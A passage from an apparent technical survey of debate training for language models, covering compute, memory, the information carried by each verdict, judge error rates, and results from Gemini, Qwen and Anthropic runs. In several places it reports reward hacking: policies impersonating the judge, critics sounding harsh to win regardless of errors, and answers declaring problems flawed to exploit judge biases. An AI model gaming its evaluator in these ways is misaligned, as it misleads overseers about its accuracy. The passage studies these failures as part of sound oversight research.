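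Other systems deal with slow episodes by dropping or postponing them. *DARTS* (2026) describes two versions. One starts more prompts than it needs and moves the unfinished ones to a later batch, which keeps the training data fresh. The other pauses long responses and resumes them after the policy update. With debates, the second version could produce a transcript that combines an answer from one policy with a critique from the next. Dropping slow debates would probably remove a disproportionate number of hard questions, which tend to need long answers.

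### Old debates and a moving opponent

The drawback of asynchronous training is that the policy learns from episodes that an older version of it produced. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the effect by increasing the number of updates they made on responses from the same policy. Performance fell as the responses became more out of date, though using two mini-batches from one policy was almost as good as using one. The drop was smaller for larger policies, but making the reward model larger didn't affect it.

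The usual correction gives each response an importance weight, which is the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. These weights become very uneven as the two policies drift apart. The effective sample size shows how much information remains:

**effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)**

Eight responses that each have a weight of 1 have an effective sample size of eight. If one of them has a weight of 10 instead, the effective sample size falls to 17² ÷ 107, or about 2.7, because that response dominates the update. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted noisy updates. Its method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adjusts the baseline reward, and it kept training stable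 on data up to 128 steps old. In debate, this method could add more training time than it saves, since Kenton and colleagues had already cut the learning rate to a quarter.

Importance weights for the proposer's answer do not correct for changes in the critic. Suppose an answer with a skipped step scored 0.75 against last week's critic, but the current critic would point out the omission and lower the score to 0.25. The stored episode still trains the proposer towards skipping the step. A full correction would multiply the answer's weight by a second weight for the critique, and products of weights vary even more than single weights.

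Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that training several cooperating models is more sensitive to stale data than training one, because an error in one model's turn affects every turn that depends on it. They don't test this on debate, where the opponent adapts to defeat the current proposer. Debate is plausibly more sensitive to stale data than single-player training, but nobody appears to have measured this.

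Experiments by Kenton and colleagues give some idea of how quickly the opponent changes during training. The researchers had proposers and critics from different points in training debate each other, comparing checkpoints 5% of the run apart. The critic kept improving for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about 40%, after which neither showed a consistent trend. A lag of a few updates is probably much shorter than 5% of a run, so modest asynchrony may be safe, especially after the early phase.

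Arnesen and colleagues trained partly on old debates. Half of the 15,024 preference pairs in their second round of training came from the first round, when the debaters were weaker. The final model still won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints. They used a variant of direct preference optimization, and Noukhovitch and colleagues found online direct preference optimization the most robust to old data. But Arnesen and colleagues didn't run a version with only fresh debates, so the effect of the old ones is unknown.

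The two phases can also overlap without any stale data. Jiang and colleagues' system computes each model's gradient, the proposed change to its weights, as soon as enough of its turns are complete. It applies the changes only when the batch is finished, so every episode in the batch comes from the same version of the models. The system ran up to 7.3 times faster than existing multi-agent frameworks, though this includes gains from better scheduling and memory use. *Seer* reports that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it is more stable. *ROLL Flash* allows some stale data but caps how many versions old a response may be.

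### Memory for one policy or two

When both players share one set of weights, as in the Gemini experiments, debate needs no more memory for the policy than one-player training does. Giving each player its own weights doubles that memory.

As a rule of thumb, full training with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Training one 30-billion-parameter policy therefore takes about 480 gigabytes, and training two takes about 960. The frozen judge takes only the memory for its weights, which is about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. A one-player run with a model judge also needs that memory.

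Separate policies also make it harder to keep the processors busy. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each model its own pool of processors for generation and updates. In the worked example, the proposer writes for 160 seconds per debate and the critic for 84. With two equal pools, the critic's pool would be idle almost half the time, even with many debates in progress. When both players share weights, any processor can generate either player's turns.

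Jiang and colleagues reduce this waste by moving processors from lightly used models to busy ones and the training data of inactive models to ordinary computer memory. Before these changes, hardware utilization during weight updates averaged 18.8%. Jiang and colleagues leave the data in place for models that train constantly, as both debaters would, because the transfers take time.

Players can be kept separate with less memory if each has its own LoRA adapter on top of a shared model. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) describes an earlier system, MAPoRL, that does this. Arnesen and colleagues also trained with adapters to save memory, but used a single model to argue both sides. Two adapters need little storage beyond that of the shared model, but they limit how much each player can change, and the Gemini result came from training all of the weights.

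## How many debates does it take to learn from wins and losses?

Debate training runs with published counts used tens of thousands of verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues collected about 20,000, and 100 steps of the Qwen project come to 51,200 debates. A run needs this many because each verdict contains very little information. The number needed grows quickly if the judge is often wrong, and debate itself adds some noise.

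### What one verdict can teach

Information theory measures information in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. If the proposer wins with probability p, a verdict is worth on average

**H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

bits. That is 1 bit at a win rate of 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. At 90%, a loss is a surprise worth 3.3 bits, but nine verdicts in ten are wins worth only 0.15 bits each.

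When two evenly matched debaters are assigned sides, each one's win rate stays near 50%. In debates between a proposer and a critic, the proposer's win rate may move away from 50%, since a proposer whose answers are nearly always right should nearly always win. The critic's reward is one minus the proposer's, so it adds no information.

Toby Ord used this limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He estimates that each token of pretraining text provides about 3 bits for most of the training. A reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens provides less than one bit in total, and so does a long software task, which may take a million tokens. By this count, debate is even less efficient, because the players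 write more text for each verdict than a proposer working alone.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to whole training runs. One of its experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, so the model could learn at most 320,000 bits from the rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so it could learn at most 5.3 million bits. For a 100-step run of the Qwen project, the limit is 51,200 bits, or 6.4 kilobytes.

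The lab concluded that even a tiny LoRA adapter has enough capacity for everything a model can learn from such training. Its smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters and matched full-parameter training on mathematics. Giving the proposer and critic separate adapters may therefore do little harm to performance, though the lab tested only one-player training with known answers.

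### Why a few bits can be enough

The number of bits in a training signal does not predict how fast a model learns from it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, points out that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining cannot do. It argues that most of the information in pretraining text is irrelevant to any particular task, while every bit of reward concerns success at the task.

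The essay supports this by comparing reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful answers, which provides a signal on every token. If the number of bits were decisive, imitation would work far better than learning from a single reward per answer, but in practice it works less well. The essay acknowledges that reinforcement learning can make only small changes to a model and so works only on models that already succeed fairly often. Ord also cautions that his figures are upper limits and that much of the information in internet text is of little value.

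The essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. Debate rewards winning, so the model may learn persuasion instead of correct answers from some of the few available bits. Direct RLAIF has the same problem, and it also provides one score per answer. The reliability of the score therefore matters more than the number of bits in determining which method trains a model faster.

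RLHF reduces the number of human judgements needed, because a fitted reward model can score any number of new answers. It doesn't reduce the number of episodes, because the policy still gets one score per answer. Those scores contain no information about human preferences beyond what the reward model learned from the comparisons. A debate verdict can contain information the judge didn't have, because the critic may point out an error that the judge would have missed. But a judge that writes out its reasoning may reach different verdicts on the same transcript, while a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time.

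### How judge errors multiply the debates

Suppose half of the proposer's answers are right and the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. A right answer wins with probability 1 − e, and a wrong one with probability e. On average, being right therefore raises the reward by

**(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e**

With a perfect judge this difference is 1, and with an error rate of 0.3 it is 0.4. The policy has to learn from the difference, but individual rewards still jump between 0 and 1. Averaging over more debates reduces this noise only with the square root of their number. A signal 0.4 times as strong therefore takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many debates to detect equally clearly. In general:

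**episodes needed, relative to a perfect judge = 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)²**

| Judge's error rate | Remaining signal | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

The increase is larger when most answers are right, because a perfect judge's rewards would then hardly vary. If 90% of answers are right, an error rate of 0.2 multiplies the number of episodes needed by 5.9 instead of 2.8.

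A critic that cut the judge's error rate from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce the episodes needed by a factor of 2.25. Whether this saves resources overall depends on how much more each episode uses. By the reconstructed figures for the Qwen project, a debate uses 1.3 times the resources of a one-player episode if the judge casts eight votes with long reasoning. The critic would then break even by cutting the error rate from 0.3 to 0.27. If the judge gives a single verdict without reasoning, the ratio is 4.3, and the error rate would have to fall to about 0.085. A method that uses half of its debates to train only the critic could double the effective ratio. With the long votes, the error rate would then have to fall to about 0.18 to break even.

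No published experiment appears to have measured this saving directly. In the Gemini experiments, debate took more steps than the baseline to reach its peak, so any saving was too small to make up for the lower learning rate and the divided batch.

The formula assumes that the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate as it rejects right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a version for judges whose two error rates differ. The signal is then 1 minus the sum of the two rates, which is called Youden's index. If the index is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, the policy learns to give wrong answers.

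A critic can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 50% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, for an index of 0.4 (1 − 0.5 − 0.1). If harsh critiques changed these rates to 20% and 40%, the index would still be 0.4, so the proposer would learn no faster even though the judge would catch far more wrong answers.

The critic also learns from the verdict, so it needs more debates if its critiques rarely change the verdict. Suppose a good critique changes the verdict in only one debate in five and a bad one never does. Good critiques then earn an average of 0.2 more reward than bad ones, and the critic needs about 25 times as many debates as it would if every good critique changed the verdict.

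Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they trained only the critic, on fixed answers they knew to be right or wrong. The critic learned to classify the answers reasonably well when they rewarded it for that directly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change, but did not test which.

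### Errors that more debates cannot fix

More episodes help only with the judge's random errors. If the judge systematically favours a particular kind of answer, further training teaches the policy to produce more answers of that kind. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers in general but 90% of those that declare the problem flawed. Its average error rate may look acceptable at first, but it rises as the policy learns to call problems flawed. The one-player policy in the Gemini experiments sometimes did this.

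*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that model judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. It proposes correcting the training for the estimated error rate. In its experiments, a small language model re-examines answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, to estimate how often the checker is wrong. To estimate a debate judge's error rate, a developer would need some trusted verdicts. Even an accurate error rate would not identify which answers the judge gets wrong. Simply rescaling the rewards also does not reduce the number of episodes needed, because it enlarges the noise as much as the signal.

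A policy may need fewer examples to learn a judge's weaknesses than to learn the task. Kenton and colleagues repeated their one-player runs with only 20% of the training questions. With rewards from known answers, the model's accuracy rose faster on the training questions but ended up lower on new ones. With rewards from the judge, the gap in reward between training questions and new ones grew much less. The researchers conclude that persuading the judge generalises more easily than mathematics. This may be because the same trick works on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

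A more efficient signal can therefore speed up reward hacking. In another one-player experiment, the judge compared two solutions, and the policy was rewarded for the one the judge preferred. The policy learned the judge's preferences more efficiently than when the judge scored single solutions, and it hacked the judge sooner.

### Giving each turn its share of the credit

A verdict applies to a whole debate, although one turn may have decided it. A proposer might give a sound answer and then lose by conceding a false objection in its rebuttal. If training gives both turns the same reward, it discourages the sound answer along with the mistake.

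The two players also need separate averages. Suppose the proposer receives 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 of the judge's votes in four debates on the same question, which leaves the critic with 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The average of all eight rewards is 0.5, so the worst answer and the best critique both get an advantage of zero. Training would then not discourage any answer or encourage any critique. With separate averages of 0.75 and 0.25, it encourages the best answer and the best critique and discourages the worst of each. The Qwen project grouped its rewards by role, and small tests suggested that this helped.

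With separate averages, the critic's reward still depends on the answer it has to criticise. Even an excellent critic should lose to a flawless solution. The prefix-then-diverge method of Kenton and colleagues solves this by keeping everything before the chosen turn fixed and playing out several alternatives for that turn. In a three-turn debate, alternative rebuttals all respond to the same critique of the same answer, so differences in their rewards can come only from the rebuttals and the judge. Alternative critiques all criticise the same answer. Alternative answers benefit less, because each gets its own critique and rebuttal, which may be better or worse by chance.

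This precision means that most of the text doesn't train the proposer to answer. With four alternatives, training the answer takes 12 messages per question, training the critique takes nine, and training the rebuttal takes six. Only four of these 27 messages are answers that the policy learns from, compared with four of 13 in a two-turn debate.

### Luck with the opponent

Even a perfectly consistent judge would give noisy rewards in debate, because the same answer may get a strong critique or a weak one. Suppose an answer wins 90% of votes after a weak critique and 30% after a strong one, and the two critiques are equally likely. Its average reward is 0.6. The variance of a single vote is 0.24, of which 0.15 comes from the judge's inconsistency and 0.09 from the difference between critiques.

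Averaging eight votes on the same debate reduces the judge's part of the variance to about 0.02 but leaves the critique's part unchanged, so the total falls only to 0.11. Eight unrelated votes would have reduced it to 0.03. Two critiques with four votes each would reduce it to 0.06. The second critique would be worthwhile if the judge's votes cost much more than the critique.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give a general formula for the value of correlated votes. They derive it for several models voting on an answer, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge's repeated votes. If ρ is the correlation between votes:

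**effective number of votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

In the example above, ρ is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375, so eight votes are worth only 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number would be worth no more than 2.7. If the judge also tends to misread a transcript in the same way each time, extra votes are worth even less.

The opponent also changes during training. A proposer that wins half of its debates now may be much better than it was a month ago, when it also won half, because the critic has improved too. The reward alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the players are still learning from further debates. It also isn't enough to rule out cycling, in which players keep relearning how to beat strategies that their opponents had abandoned. Kenton and colleagues found no clear cycling when they ran debates between checkpoints.

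### Groups that teach nothing

Methods that compare answers within a group learn nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. When each reward is a single win-or-lose verdict and the win rate is 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all wins or all losses. That share rises to 43% at a win rate of 90% and to 92% at 99%.

One remedy is to generate extra groups and discard the unanimous ones, as Liu, Chen and colleagues do when they train models for question-answering debates. They reward answers by checking them against known solutions. At a 90% success rate, discarding unanimous groups means generating about 1.8 groups for each one the policy learns from.

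A noisy judge makes it harder to know which groups to discard. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, eight correct answers will all win in only 17% of cases. In the other cases, the group looks informative, but its rewards differ only because the judge made mistakes.

Some methods amplify this noise. Liu, Chen and colleagues follow the common practice of dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a judge votes eight times on each of eight answers, and 63 of the 64 votes favour the proposer. After the division, the answer with the one unfavourable vote gets an advantage of −2.65. It would have got the same advantage if all eight votes had been unfavourable. The Qwen project only subtracted the average, which would give −0.11 for one unfavourable vote and −0.875 for eight.

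### Rewarding the judge's confidence

A win-or-lose reward is the same whether the judge is 51% or 99% sure of its verdict, even though the less certain verdict provides less evidence. Using the judge's confidence as the reward preserves this difference. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry up to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

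Arnesen and colleagues tested graded rewards in 2024 experiments on reading comprehension. The debaters could read the short story each question was about, but the judge could read only the passages they quoted.

The debaters started from a long-context version of Llama-3-8B and first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4 Turbo. The judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model that the researchers fine-tuned on human verdicts on 1,611 transcripts. About 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. The judge was overconfident when asked to state its confidence as a number. The researchers got more accurate values from the probability it assigned to each debater's name when it chose a winner.

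For the main training, they modified direct preference optimization. The standard method takes two responses to the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the better one, however small the difference. Their version sets a target for how strongly the model should prefer it:

**target preference = σ(γ × (C₁ − C₂))**

C₁ and C₂ are the judge's confidence in the debater's side after each speech. The constant γ is 7, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The target is 0.996 if the two confidence values are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.52 if they are 0.51 and 0.50. The standard method would use a target of 1 in both cases.

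The four transcripts from each debate came from two versions of one debater's first speech, each followed by two versions of its second speech. A second speech's score was the judge's confidence at the end of its debate. A first speech's score was the average over the two debates that contained it, so it depended less on one lucky or unlucky continuation.

Each debate produced three pairs of speeches. Each of the two training rounds held one debate for each side of 1,252 questions, which added 7,512 pairs and required 10,016 verdicts.

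The researchers also tried using the logarithm of the confidence and its log-odds as rewards, which give much more weight to differences near certainty. In log-odds, a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts about six times as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6. After one round of training, both models beat one trained with the standard method, winning 67% of debates with the logarithm and 71% with the log-odds. They lost to the model trained on the confidence itself, winning 41% and 42% of debates. So keeping the size of the difference in confidence mattered more than the exact formula.

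By the end of training, the judge was four percentage points more accurate than it was with debaters that had only imitated speeches. Training did not bring a similar gain with consultants, which argued without an opponent. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. If the judge's errors were independent, then by the noise formula, consultancy would need 2.25 times as many episodes as debate.

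Most of that advantage probably came from the judge hearing both sides. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read arguments for opposite answers from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Debate's advantage over this setup is only 1.17 by the formula. The researchers found little evidence that the debaters' replies to each other affected the verdicts.

Debate may still have helped with systematic errors. When the researchers had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. After training, debaters also quoted almost twice as much text from the story as before, while consultants quoted 70% less. The consultants seem to have learned what persuaded one judge, and more training episodes would have made the problem worse.

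## How did real debate training runs compare with their baselines?

In the largest published comparison, debate reached 74.7% accuracy on competition-style mathematics, while one-player training with the same judge peaked at 72.6%. Debate took longer to reach its peak, and nobody has published how much compute either method used. In the smaller Qwen project, debate also improved the proposer's answers, but the judge became less accurate during training.

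### The Gemini runs

Kenton and colleagues used a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They randomly split the problems evenly into training and validation sets, and counted an answer as correct if its final result matched the reference. Only the RLVR run used the reference answers to compute rewards.

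The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems when it attempted them itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

| Training method | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-player RLAIF | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Debate, two turns | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Debate's peak was 2.1 percentage points above the one-player peak, and RLVR's was 4.7 points above it. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between one-player training with a fallible judge and RLVR, which trains with known answers. The policy started at about 66%, so its gain from debate was up to a third larger than its gain from one-player training.

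The methods differed more after their peaks. In the one-player runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The rate at which the policy impersonated the judge reached about 90% by 30% of the way through training and almost 100% by 60%. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed level.

To measure hacking, the researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and TN are the numbers of answers that the judge rightly accepts and rightly rejects, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, then:

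**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))**

Suppose 73 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 66 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.59. If the policy becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 72 right answers and 24 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.22, while the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96. In the one-player runs, the MCC also fell as the reward rose, but under debate it stayed stable for much longer.

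The researchers also tried instructing the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction. Each method reached about the same peak accuracy as it had with normal instructions, and debate's peak was again higher. In one of the one-player runs, which used a deliberately weakened judge, the policy took about the first 20% of training to learn to ignore the instruction.

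### How firm the two-point gain is

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats every sampled answer as independent, although answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for the difference, so the gap of 2.1 points is three standard errors. If four sampled answers provide only as much information as one independent answer, the standard error doubles and the probability falls to about 93%.

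The intervals also reflect the number of answers, not the small number of runs. The three one-player runs differ only in their random seed. Of the four debate runs, three have different word limits for the critique and the fourth has a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues pooled them after checking that their training curves and peaks were similar.

The 45% figure is less certain because it depends on a single RLVR run. The 2.1-point gain would be about a third of the gap if the true RLVR peak were at the top of that run's 95% interval, and about two-thirds if it were at the bottom.

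The way the researchers chose the peaks may also slightly favour debate. They took each run's best three-step window on the validation questions. A curve that stays flat for more than half of the run has more chances to produce a high-scoring window by chance than one that rises and then falls.

None of this casts much doubt on the finding that debate avoided the later decline. Kenton and colleagues consider that finding more important than the higher peak. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) credits them with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking relative to standard RLAIF, but says that preventing models from exploiting the judge is still an open problem.

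The result might not apply to other tasks. On tasks with no objectively right answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. But the mathematics test may also understate what debate can do, because the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was right. Even after the critic pointed out a faulty step, the judge still had to work that out, which is harder than confirming that the step is faulty.

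### How much slower debate was

Kenton and colleagues report progress only as a percentage of the run, so the number of training steps is unknown. They write that accuracy in the one-player runs "quickly peaks and then decreases", but they don't say when it peaked.

Debate ran at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's answers. If progress were proportional to both, debate would need 4 × 2 = 8 times as many steps to match the baseline. Kenton and colleagues do not give this figure, and it is only a rough estimate because progress may not be proportional to either.

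The published results allow a partial check of whether debate was eight times slower. Debate made all of its improvement in the first 40% of the run and needed about three-quarters of that improvement to match the one-player peak. At a steady pace, it would have reached that level after about 30% of the run, though it probably did so earlier, since improvement usually slows down over a run. If debate was eight times slower, the one-player runs must have peaked within the first 4% of training. That is possible, but impersonation of the judge didn't reach a rate of 90% until the 30% mark, which would fit a later peak and a smaller slowdown at least as well.

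The slowdown might also be smaller because both players share the same weights, so practice at finding errors could help the policy avoid making them. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, which would slow training further.

The lower learning rate also makes the main result harder to interpret. A one-player run at a quarter of the learning rate would presumably take longer to start hacking its judge, so some of debate's stability may come from learning more slowly. Slower learning alone doesn't easily explain why debate levelled off above the one-player peak, or why both players had stopped improving by then, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise a model's peak accuracy. The main comparison has no one-player run at the lower rate. Such a run would help to settle this, and it would need no critic or new software.

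### The ratio at two levels of accuracy

At 72.6%, the one-player peak, the overhead ratio is finite, and its size depends on when the one-player runs reached that peak.

The table below assumes that debate reached 72.6% after 30% of the run, that all runs had the same number of steps, and that adding a critic makes each episode cost 15% more. The 15% comes from the earlier estimate for a Gemini judge that votes eight times, which used prices for newer models than the ones in these runs.

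| One-player run reaches 72.6% after | Steps for debate, relative to one-player | Cost of debate, relative to one-player |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of the run (the eightfold guess) | 8 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 3 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Most of the overhead in the first two rows comes from the extra steps, and very little comes from the critic's text. A developer who wanted to reduce it would therefore gain more from finding a way to raise the learning rate safely than from shortening the critiques. For targets below 72.6%, one-player training would probably also use less compute, since it learns faster early on.

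One-player training never reached 74.7%, so the ratio has no finite value at that level. A developer might reach 74.7% in another way, such as using a stronger judge or a lower learning rate, but Kenton and colleagues did not compare the resources needed for debate with those needed for such alternatives.

The ratios at 72.6% also assume that the developer can stop one-player training at its peak, which requires knowing which answers are right. To detect a drop of two percentage points between two checkpoints at two standard errors, the developer would need about 4,000 labelled answers from each. For a drop of five points, it would need just over 600 from each. It would need fewer if it tested both checkpoints on the same questions. Labels are cheap for competition mathematics, but they may be expensive or impossible to get for the tasks debate is intended for. Without labels, the developer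 is likely to train for too long and get a worse model than the one-player peak suggests.

Overtraining is less harmful with debate, but it still wastes compute. A developer who ran the whole schedule would train for 2.5 times as many steps as the policy needed to reach its plateau. The debates between checkpoints described earlier could help the developer decide when to stop, because they don't require known answers. But the same judge decides who wins them, so the developer cannot tell from them whether a player has become more accurate or only more persuasive.

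### The costs that Kenton and colleagues list

Besides the extra steps, Kenton and colleagues note that the players must either share weights, which risks interference between them, or use separate weights, which doubles the memory. They add that debate makes the software more complex and reinforcement learning harder in general.

The list gives a figure only for memory, which doubled. It leaves out the critic's tokens and the judge's extra input. That omission is reasonable if the judge's eight long votes made up most of the compute per episode.

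It also leaves out failed runs, although the paper describes several. Kenton and colleagues write that balancing the game took care and iteration. In preliminary runs without a word limit on critiques, the critic quickly came to dominate. A team using debate for a new kind of task might have to repeat some of this work. Getting to a first successful run could then take several times as much compute as the final configuration alone, though the researchers don't say how many preliminary runs they needed.

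### The Qwen runs

The Qwen project trained debaters on questions from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. It compared two-turn and four-turn debate with consultancy and RLVR. The researchers expected consultancy to do worst and RLVR best. They ran each method with the small Llama judge and again with the stronger Qwen judge. The published curves come from a single random seed.

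Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate finished between consultancy and RLVR in accuracy, as the researchers had predicted. With the stronger judge, the methods no longer differed clearly. That judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had few errors to correct. With that judge, debate used more compute for no visible benefit.

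By the earlier estimate, the longer debate used about 4.4 times as much compute as a lone proposer before judging, and the researchers did not adjust for this. With the same compute, they could have trained the consultant for about four times as many steps or tried several better prompts for it. Either might have closed the gap with the Llama judge, though extra training might instead have taught the consultant to exploit that judge.

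The researchers acknowledge that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also had not run all the controls they wanted, including one with a critic that doesn't learn. They present the runs as an illustration and make no claim about which method is better.

Unlike the proposer's accuracy, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps of the four-turn debate, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to sound harsh and certain whether or not it had found an error. The stronger judge's accuracy declined in the same way, but later and less severely.

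The proposer could keep improving while the judge got worse because the proposer learns from differences in reward between answers, and those can persist even if most correct answers lose. Suppose the judge at first rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Later, it rejects 60% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A correct answer then wins 40% of its debates and a wrong one 10%, so correct answers still earn more reward on average. But the difference has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 30. If half of the answers are correct, the proposer now needs about three times as many debates to learn the same amount. A critic that exploits the judge can therefore increase the number of debates needed for training long before the proposer's accuracy starts to fall.

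The Gemini runs, which avoided this decline, trained a policy that had more left to learn. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model had largely mastered both solving and judging its problems before training began. The Qwen project also allowed critiques almost four times as long. Without a word limit, the Gemini critic also learned to exploit the judge, so short critiques may explain more of the difference than the choice of model. No experiment has varied one of these factors across the two setups while holding the others fixed.

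### An earlier run at Anthropic

Both 2026 experiments had one-player baselines, but an earlier attempt, described in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not. It trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue about passages that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one argument for its assigned answer without reading its opponent's. Previous attempts at Anthropic had run into trouble because the models often failed to engage with each other over several turns.

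The reward was the difference between the scores the judge gave the two answers before choosing one. Radhakrishnan at first added a reward for general writing quality, from a separate preference model, but later found it wasn't needed. Every debate trained the policy on both arguments, one with a positive reward and the other with an equal negative reward.

Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to some of the same 1,586 training questions. The judge's accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A second judge, which saw the questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. The benefit of reading the arguments therefore grew from about 6 percentage points to 11.

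The judge's own training may account for all of this growth. Radhakrishnan found no strong tendency for judges to be more accurate with stronger debaters, and Arnesen and colleagues later cited the update as having failed to significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The update showed that a short run could make debaters more persuasive. However, it gives no compute figures and has no run in which a single model learned to persuade the same judge, so it can't be used to calculate an overhead ratio.

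### Runs that matched or counted a resource

None of these three projects reports matching total compute between debate training and a one-player alternative. Kenton and colleagues matched the number of judgements in a side experiment, where the judge chose between two solutions from one-player training. To do this, they gave the ordinary one-player run seven votes instead of eight. Their main comparison matched the votes per episode, but debate needed more steps.

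*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) does report matched token and compute budgets, but for a more elaborate game. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one to break down further, ideally one where the estimator is badly wrong. When the claims are simple enough, an outside model checks the last claim. The baselines were a single model that answers directly and a more conventional debate with a challenger.

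The game failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed little information. Guan and Hou argue that scale is only part of the problem, because the theory behind the game assumes that players find near-optimal strategies, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. But they started from a model with only 1 billion parameters and ran at most 100 iterations, updating the prover on every fifth, so it received at most 20 updates. Such a small run is weak evidence about debate with capable models, even though the budgets were matched.

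The clearest published saving comes from *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a related method in which the models don't have to persuade a judge. One model was trained to write short biographies and another, the critic, to pick out facts that were likely to be wrong. An external checker compared those facts with Wikipedia. The critic earned a reward only if the checker confirmed the error; otherwise the writer did.

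The alternative, checking every fact, took 438,949 calls to the checker for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model and brought the share of correct facts to 86.7%. Training with the critic took 76,800 calls, 5.7 times fewer, and reached 88.9%. For four-sentence biographies, training with the critic took 4.4 times fewer calls. The saving was larger for longer biographies because they contain more facts, while the critic always proposed four checks per biography.

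The number of calls doesn't include the compute for running and training the critic, so the total reduction could be much smaller than 5.7 times. It would be largest where each check takes much more time or compute than generating text, for example if a person had to do it. Debate could reduce the work of checking in the same way if the judge only had to examine the flaw that the critic named. In the Gemini runs, the judge still worked through the whole solution, eight times per debate.

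## Which parts of a debate can be left out?

The rebuttal is the easiest part to leave out if the judge can check an argument on its own. Leaving the critic untrained would save much more, because the whole batch could then train the proposer. But the two groups that have tried this disagree about whether an untrained critic helps.

### Rebuttals

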